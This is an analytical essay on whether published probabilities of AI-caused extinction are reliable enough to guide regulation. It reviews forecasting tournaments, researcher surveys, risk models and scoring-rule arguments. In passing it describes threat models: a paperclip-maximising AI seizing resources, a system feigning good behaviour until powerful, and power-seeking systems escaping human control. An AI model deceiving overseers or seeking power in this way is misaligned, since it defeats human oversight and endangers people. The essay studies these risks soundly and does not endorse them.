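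A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. There are four equally likely combinations, with overall risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is below 10% in three of them, because one low probability is enough to make the product low. With six steps, an even larger share of the combinations produce a low risk.

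The average of the four risks is still 25%, though, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the steps vary independently. In the survey, the average risk would likewise stay near 18.7% however much the answers varied. A figure as low as 1.6% therefore describes a typical result from the distribution, not the average.

A regulator who has to decide now should use the average. In the two-step example, most of the danger comes from the one combination in four with a risk of 81%, which the typical figure of 9% barely reflects. The spread matters more if the regulator can wait and find out which combination is real. The essay recommends spending much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, which makes sense whether the average or the typical figure is the better summary.

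With the payoffs used earlier, the regulator would restrict the system under either estimate. Restricting it is worth 40, while allowing it is worth about −62 at 1.6% and about −1,789 at 18.7%.

The essay acknowledges that some people interpreted the survey questions differently and that the calculation covers only one kind of catastrophe. The result also depends on the assumption that catastrophe requires every step. If there are several separate routes to catastrophe, a low probability for one does not lower the probability of the others.

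### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Other researchers have asked people for the overall probability. The largest early effort was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

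Participants spent months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. They reasoned that making a careful, honest estimate would be the best way to predict other participants' careful estimates.

The two medians used earlier for AI extinction by 2100, 3% from the AI experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters, come from this tournament. Forecasts also varied within each group. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. Among the superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more and a quarter gave close to zero.

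The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, so a disaster that killed almost everyone might not count. Participants separately forecast catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median probability of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

Months of argument in the tournament changed few minds, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group ended with a median forecast of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. These forecasts aren't directly comparable with the tournament's because they used a broader definition of existential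 catastrophe, which included some severe falls in population or well-being.

A regulator who accepts subjective probabilities can take a weighted average of the conflicting estimates. Giving the tournament's two medians equal weight produces 1.69%, well above the break-even probability. Giving the superforecasters 90% of the weight produces 0.64%, still just above break-even. High estimates have a large effect on the average, so the regulator needs to be very confident in the superforecasters to allow the system.

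This is probably the best argument that the numbers are good enough to use. But it treats the medians as evidence about AI, and it is unclear how strong that evidence is. Neither group has seen how a forecast like this one turned out. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and the AI experts' knowledge is mostly about how the technology works.

### Surveys of AI researchers

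Surveys reach many more people but take much less effort to answer. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that about 20,000 researchers had received invitations, so most did not take part.

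Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the range is 0% to 70%.

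Half the researchers answered this question with a probability of 5% or less, so Tokson's claim that a majority of AI experts put it at 10% or more isn't true here. But a variant that asked specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI had a median of 10%.

The wording seems to affect the answers in another way. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also asked researchers to suppose that machines could eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. This category is broader than extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumes that very powerful AI will exist. Both differences should make the probability higher, yet the mean is little more than half of 16.2%. People may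 give lower probabilities to a disaster when they also have to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concludes that existential danger was not their main concern. This doesn't contradict a median of 5%, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about harms they consider almost certain.

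### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

AI has advanced a great deal since the tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel to follow its progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes the panel's design and early results, reports that roughly half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so the typical expert is far from sure of the number they give.

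Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in 2022. This time they gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares the panel's medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with those from the tournament.

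| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even when assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave forecasts for 2100 that were no higher than those of the AI experts in 2022. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that four years of progress in AI raised expert estimates. It also doesn't show that anyone became less worried, because the panels had different members.

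The difference between the slow and rapid scenarios is more informative. The median risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario for both 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Forecasters on both sides explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt effective safeguards before one killed a tenth of humanity. We will know by 2030 whether progress was slow or rapid, so that part of the uncertainty should disappear.

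The disaster in these forecasts, the death of a tenth of humanity, would leave more than seven billion people alive, and civilization might recover. AI catastrophe as defined here should therefore be less likely, except that it also includes humanity permanently losing power, which could happen without mass deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports new forecasts relevant to the first step of Carlsmith's argument. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AI will outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century. If it does, the superforecasters' median date is 2047. Superforecasters were the least worried group in 2022, but they expect very capable AI, so their low estimates of extinction must come mostly from doubts about the later steps.

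People can check some forecasts about the early steps. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviews a survey that asked participants to predict AI scores on several tests. The median prediction was accurate for most of the tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the participants also gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. Their success with test scores is a reason to listen to them about how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show how well they can judge what happens after that.

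Some of the highest estimates come from people inside AI companies. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported in September that a senior Anthropic researcher gave that estimate after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) identifies the researcher as Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, and says the estimate covers the next decade. It also lists an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

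These three numbers measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. Williams's figure is a warning about what happens without a policy response, so someone could accept it and still think catastrophe is unlikely if they expected governments to act.

The newest estimates come from language models. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 of them the 2023 survey's extinction question, five times at every available setting. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, tended to give higher estimates. The models appear to agree in a way that human forecasters do not, and a range entirely above 0.59% would be enough for the regulator.

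But the models learned from overlapping text, which probably included published estimates of this probability. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models are unlikely to have made an independent judgment. Treating them as 241 additional forecasters would mostly count the human forecasts again.

A regulator can also ask whether the danger is acceptable without asking for its probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the US national security professionals surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global leadership in AI. This resembles saying that *p* is at or above the break-even probability. Two people can agree on that while giving very different values of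 *p*, though they may also have different limits in mind.

### Quantitative risk models

Engineers usually estimate the risk of an accident by modelling how it would happen. They measure what they can and ask experts about the rest. Researchers began to apply this approach to advanced AI in earnest in 2025, mainly to harms smaller than human extinction.

The non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts link these estimates to AI systems' scores on hacking tests, so researchers can update the results when a stronger system appears. A simulation then combines the estimates by repeatedly drawing values from their probability distributions, much as *'Dissolving' AI Risk* does.

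In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of biological threats, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to about 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place.

These projects have an advantage over forecasts of extinction because some of their inputs are observable. Cyberattacks happen every day, and researchers can test whether an AI system helps with a laboratory problem. The conclusions still rely heavily on expert judgment, but people can correct parts of their models as evidence comes in.

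Neither project models AI catastrophe. An epidemic that killed everyone would kill about 80,000 times as many people as one with 100,000 deaths, and it would have to reach isolated communities and overcome every attempt to stop it. Extrapolating from the smaller epidemic is therefore not enough to estimate the probability of the larger one.

European rules don't fill this gap either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of several kinds of large-scale harm. It names four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and humans losing control of a model, which is the closest to Carlsmith's scenario. But developers can give their estimates in words, so a company can call loss of control "unlikely" and its impact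 "high" without stating a percentage. The code also doesn't call for a separate probability of human extinction.

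## The argument that these numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024) that governments should not act on any published probability of human extinction from AI. They think a government that acts on a forecast must justify the forecast to people who doubt it, and that nobody has justified the published ones. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to one-off events, or to companies using such forecasts privately.

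Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a doubter. The forecaster can count similar past cases, deduce the probability from a reliable model of how the world works, or ask the doubter to trust the forecaster's judgment. Knight's three ways of arriving at a probability were much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no reliable model, so forecasters can rely only on judgment, and nobody can check whose judgment is good.

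### Past cases

A car insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the insurer's choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. In 2015, forecasters could have compared a Greek exit from the euro to failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements, or forced changes of currency. Choosing one is much harder still for human extinction caused by AI. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

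One reply is that every event is unique if described in enough detail. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention this view and report ways to make forecasts of seemingly unique political events more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so the dispute is about how much similarity a forecast needs. A regulator needs enough similarity that the plausible reference classes all put the probability of the danger on the same side of the break-even probability. The reference classes for AI don't do this, because past inventions suggest a much lower probability than the arrival of a more capable species does.

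In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that forecasts can be useful even without a clear reference class. Hickman works for the forecasting website Metaculus, which asked its users in December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Their combined forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

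This is a good example of forecasters making sense of conflicting evidence about an unusual event. But countries had invaded their neighbours before, and everyone learned the answer within three months. The case supports forecasting some events that look unique, and gives much less support to a forecast of human extinction by 2100.

### A model of how it happens

Scientists can estimate the probability of some catastrophes nobody has seen, such as a very large asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extend the pattern to impacts larger than any on record. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and destroy agriculture worldwide. The frequency of impacts with at least that much energy gives the probability of catastrophe.

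An unprecedented AI catastrophe could become a risk in the narrow sense if people had evidence like this. Narayanan and Kapoor think people lack it, because the main unknowns are how the technology will develop and how people will govern it. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match humans by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were sound, it couldn't be used to predict whether people will lose control of AI.

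A reliable estimate requires an understanding of the underlying mechanism as well as plenty of data. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover attacks across about three orders of magnitude in size, and the extrapolation adds seven more. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower. The slope also changed a great deal during the 50 years, so the past pattern may not hold in the future.

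Researchers can do something similar to the asteroid calculation for one small part of the AI problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method for estimating how often a language model will produce rare harmful outputs by extrapolating from the most worrying results in a small sample of prompts to the much larger number that people will send when the model is in use. In tests with samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, its errors on a logarithmic scale were at most about a quarter of those of a standard alternative. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train models so that people can forecast their worst failures on many tasks from their performance on a few. Both methods need an existing system, so they can't show how a future system will behave or whether its developers will ignore a warning.

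A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. The usual probability of an asteroid impact assumes that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no equivalent baseline, because people build it and usually try to make it do what they want, so every estimate of AI catastrophe includes a guess about how hard they will try. The reader concluded that such probabilities are useless. But forecasters can avoid much of the problem by stating their assumptions, as Marcus Williams did when he estimated a 70% risk if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

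### Why a good record may hide bad estimates of rare events

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, participants in the 2022 tournament mostly speculated as anyone might. For example, they suggested that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

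Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's better record is no reason to believe their estimate of extinction risk from AI. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. Narayanan and Kapoor say A could have earned that record on everyday questions while greatly overestimating rare events, because that mistake would hardly affect the standard scores.

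The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A higher logarithmic score is better, as is a lower Brier score. Both are "proper" scores, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the true probability. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, and one forecaster reports 0.1% while another reports 1%:

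| Score and forecast | If the event doesn't happen | If it happens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 0.1% | −0.0010 | −6.91 | −0.0079 |
| Logarithmic, 1% | −0.0101 | −4.61 | −0.0146 |
| Brier, 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.00100 |
| Brier, 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.00108 |

The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten but loses only 0.0067 on average with the logarithmic score and 0.00008 with the Brier score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that the two scores differ because the logarithmic score depends on the ratio between forecasts, while the Brier score depends on the absolute difference. Here the absolute difference is less than one percentage point. Luck on ordinary questions easily hides such small losses. For example, someone who correctly gives an event a 70% chance gets a logarithmic score of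 −0.36 if it happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to work out how long the mistake could stay hidden. Forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them, and so does G, except that G never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%. They ask how many questions each must answer to give F a 95% chance of having the better score:

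- The floor matters only when the true probability is below ε, which is true of a fraction ε of the questions.
- On those questions, F's average advantage is proportional to ε with the logarithmic score and to ε² with the Brier score. Across all the questions, it is therefore proportional to ε² or ε³.
- Luck makes each score vary from question to question, with a variance of roughly 0.1. In the average over *N* questions, the typical effect of luck is about √(0.1/*N*).
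- For F's advantage to stand out, √(0.1/*N*) must be well below ε² or ε³, so *N* must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

If ε is 0.01, that comes to a hundred million questions for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare events.

This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so either could do better through luck. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and luck on those cancels out. The number of questions needed then falls to about 10/ε², or roughly 100,000, with either score. Only about 1,000 of these have true probabilities below 1%, and the rest don't help to distinguish the forecasters. An examiner who used only questions to which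 G answered 1% would therefore need about 1,000.

Large errors in forecast probabilities are easier to detect than small ones. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, the probability that none of them happens is only about 5% if the forecasts are right. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million would almost certainly fail this test. But whoever runs the test must choose events by their forecast probabilities, not by whether they happened. As *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains, scoring only the extreme events that occurred makes a proper scoring rule improper, because it favours forecasters who always predict disaster.

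Testing forecasts gets harder as the probabilities fall. Serafini and colleagues compared two earthquake forecasts across 10,000 areas. One gave each area a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gave a third of that. Even when one forecast was exactly right, the logarithmic and Brier scores identified it with confidence only 15% to 30% of the time. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that no proper score can distinguish the true distribution of a quantity such as rainfall from a forecast that is wrong only about its extremes. They developed separate tests for extremes and tried them on European rainfall forecasts.

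Simulations offer another way to check estimates of rare events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused a city-building game at 30 points and replayed it 1,000 times from each, which gave them close estimates of the true probabilities. They then asked 24 AI models to forecast events such as disasters. For events with an average probability of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, although more capable models overestimated less. Any imprecise forecaster would overestimate these events to some extent, because Lee and colleagues chose them for their low probabilities, which left far more room for errors upwards than downwards. In a second game, the same models underestimated events of middling probability. The experiment shows that researchers can measure overestimation, but not that people overestimate AI risk.

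It is harder to know whether forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. Someone could test forecasters on a thousand possible bank failures and dam collapses, but the best of them might still be bad at judging the risk of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who predicts elections very well and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

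Forecasters' track records give little help in judging whether these numbers are reliable. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, acknowledge that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that seemed to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of coming true. They see good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero for rarer events, though nobody knows how quickly. Forecasters can show some skill over long periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. But those specialists could learn from earlier cases of countries acquiring nuclear weapons, and regulators may not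 be able to wait 25 years to find out whether a forecast was right.

The 2022 tournament provides the most direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters were worse at predicting AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's extinction estimates deserve weight, it is the superforecasters'. These results weaken that claim, although they don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

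### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety. Both groups then hear their views repeated by colleagues. Election forecasters who always favoured the incumbent would be proved wrong within a few elections, but forecasts of extinction aren't corrected in any comparable way.

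Some evidence from the tournament fits this account. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think people may look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be proved wrong. But someone who expects only much more advanced systems to be dangerous would also make moderate short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones.

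Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of the plausible range. This argument doesn't work as stated. If the true probability is 0.1%, forecasting 0.01% instead lowers the score by 0.0014 on average, while forecasting 1% lowers it by 0.0067. The underestimate would have to be about two thousandfold to lower the average score as much as the tenfold overestimate does.

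In a footnote, they say more accurately that proper scores encourage people to report the mean of their range, although the median may be closer to what those people believe. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% has a median of 0.1% but a mean of about 3.4%. But a regulator needs the mean, as in the earlier two-step example, so reporting it isn't a bias.

The wording of the question can matter far more. titotal cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which college graduates gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 2%. When the institute instead gave examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for the odds as "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. The first answer is above the regulator's break-even probability of 0.59% and the second is far below it. Experts have presumably thought more about the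 subject and may be harder to sway, but most of their published estimates are percentages too.

Modesty can also push estimates up. In another of titotal's examples, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked how likely a huge eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. He says 5%, because anything lower would seem overconfident, but the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Other mistakes push estimates down. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by dividing the race into six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked how much success at one stage improved Trump's chances at the next. A calculation like Carlsmith's can go wrong in the same way. titotal also thinks people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and may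 avoid distressing information. These errors help explain why estimates differ by so many orders of magnitude, but nobody knows whether they make the typical estimate too high or too low.

### What people mean when they give a number

Some of the disagreement may come from different conventions about when it is acceptable to state a probability. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Under one, people report the probability their reasoning implies, while under the other they first adjust it for the possibility that their whole way of thinking is wrong. For example, someone asked two centuries ago to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have considered every science then known and still missed computer science.

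A speaker who follows the first convention might say that AI has a 90% chance of causing extinction. A listener who follows the second will think that nobody can predict the future well enough to say that, and the two end up arguing about confidence rather than AI. Ngo suggests that the speaker explain their reasoning instead, perhaps by saying "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive".

This would probably improve many conversations, but it doesn't determine what a regulator should do. Allowing for mistakes in one's reasoning may also leave the estimate high or even raise it. If the speaker accepts a 40% chance that the reasoning behind the 90% is wrong, and would put the risk at 1% in that case, the overall estimate is still about 54%. A sceptic whose reasoning implies a risk of 0.01% might accept a 10% chance that it is wrong, and put the risk at 10% in that case. The sceptic's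 overall estimate would then rise to about 1%, enough for the regulator in the example to restrict the system.

Hickman defends numbers as a way to make disagreements clearer. In one example, a sceptic puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. After a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the US power grid for a day, the sceptic moves to one in a thousand and the worried person to 10.2%. The sceptic had given such an attack only a 1% chance, while the worried person had given it 80% and so learned little from it.

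The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because someone who gives the attack a 1% chance and extinction a one-in-a-million chance can't put the chance of extinction above one in 10,000 if the attack happens. But this supports Hickman's case for using numbers, since nobody would have noticed the mistake if the sceptic had only promised to become "much more worried".

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that officials often turn the numbers back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower. But officials can misunderstand words too, and Khan's number showed how much her use of the label differed from theirs.

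### Whether the doubt favours either side

Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can justify a high probability, nobody can justify a low one either. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the essay to dismiss the danger. In the regulator's case, the argument undermines any claim that *p* is below 0.59% as well as any claim that it is above.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their estimates, which is why they discuss only the reasons those estimates might be too high. This is a political argument about who has the burden of proof, and it doesn't make a low estimate any better founded. They also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, but leave the argument for a later essay. They can argue this without a value of *p*, because people can have reasons to think a measure will backfire without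 knowing how great the danger is. But they need some evidence about the effects of restrictions, and they face many of the same unknowns about technology and government.

Judgments of probability are also hard to avoid altogether. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a government can't take precautions against every disaster someone describes, so it has to decide which ones are too improbable to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment when they use an alien invasion as an example of something governments can sensibly ignore. Alien invasions have no reference class, no theory and no forecasters with a track record, yet most people would agree that one is very unlikely in the next ten years. titotal can't give an exact probability that Vladimir Putin will die by slipping on a banana peel next year, but is sure that it is tiny.

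People can therefore be confident that a probability is below some limit without having a good estimate of it. The argument shows that AI catastrophe isn't a risk in the narrow sense, because none of the published numbers is supported by relevant frequencies, a tested model or a record of judging similar events. It doesn't show that nothing can be known about the probability.

AI catastrophe is a case of bounded uncertainty only if someone can justify limits on its probability. The range of published estimates doesn't justify such limits, because the estimates are opinions and could all be wrong in the same direction. To decide by expected value, the regulator would need good grounds for an upper limit below 0.59% or a lower limit above it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their objection as empirical and accept that better evidence could overcome it. Some of that evidence could come from testing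 AI systems and their safeguards, but the regulator would also need evidence about how companies and governments will use the systems.

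## Whether to wait until research settles the question

A regulator might do best to wait if better evidence could show how dangerous advanced AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this possibility in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and classify one route to AI catastrophe as a "speculative" risk.

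### An asteroid and a nuclear war

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its orbit already determined whether it would hit, so the 2% reflected only imprecise measurement, and further measurements settled the question. But when an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next decade, the uncertainty is mostly about events that haven't happened yet, and more observation probably won't remove it.

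Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and research could determine whether it is. By this definition, the asteroid was a speculative risk, but nuclear war isn't. They also classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning an AI system doing enormous damage by pursuing goals its makers never intended. This classification doesn't cover catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass death.

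Narayanan and Kapoor's example is an old thought experiment in which someone tells an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes the goal literally, gains control of the world's resources and uses up those that humans need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor think this relies on doubtful assumptions about how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail an early test, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A cleverer system might pretend to behave well until it had enough power to stop, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for. They call the risk speculative because research can show whether these assumptions hold.

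They recommend funding research on AI's dangers, monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, and judging every AI policy partly by how much evidence it produces. They oppose policies that would limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, but they don't say that governments should ignore speculative risks. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, responds to their essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It acknowledges that the essay makes no explicit recommendation about speculative risks, but takes the classification to suggest that policymakers should not focus on them, and gives two replies.

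### Whether AI is like the asteroid

The AI Futures Project first replies that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasts of nuclear war vary too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters also disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. A forecaster could start with a rate based on the one nuclear conflict of the past 80 years, but nobody would stick to that rate after seeing Vladimir Putin launch a nuclear weapon on live television. Both dangers also depend on facts that only a few people know or that nobody knows yet, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon and whether future AI systems will behave like agents. Someone who knew the whole future would give either event a probability of 0% or 100%.

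The disagreement among forecasters doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they define speculative risks by what research could discover, and people can disagree even about a risk that is certainly above zero. The point about unknown facts is stronger, because it shows that nuclear war is partly like the asteroid. A spy who learned Xi's plans could greatly change the estimate. The AI Futures Project accepts that the AI case is harder than the nuclear one but considers this a difference of degree.

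AI catastrophe seems to combine both kinds of doubt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that current training methods will produce systems that seek power, and a 20% chance that people would fail to stop such systems. The probability of catastrophe is then 2%, the same as for YR4. Perfect research into the training methods would change that probability to either zero or 20%. It could not raise the probability to 100%, because stopping such systems would still depend on what companies and governments do.

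Those choices also affect the first number. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the danger depends heavily on how carefully people train, inspect and govern AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice "with some fixed, random probability of disaster". If he is right, researchers can't measure the probability as astronomers measured an orbit, because it has no single true value until people decide what to build.

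### What early 2020 shows

The AI Futures Project also replies that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the category made sense. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about COVID-19. "Growthers" saw how quickly the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world usually doesn't change that fast, and they distrusted predictions that needed several unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily in other countries. The AI Futures Project thinks people who set aside speculative risks are repeating the base-raters' mistake.

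One example chosen with hindsight can't show that people who rely on base rates are usually wrong. The AI Futures Project mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a possible counterexample. It replies that people should use their best judgment under uncertainty, and objects only to treating great uncertainty about a danger as certainty of safety.

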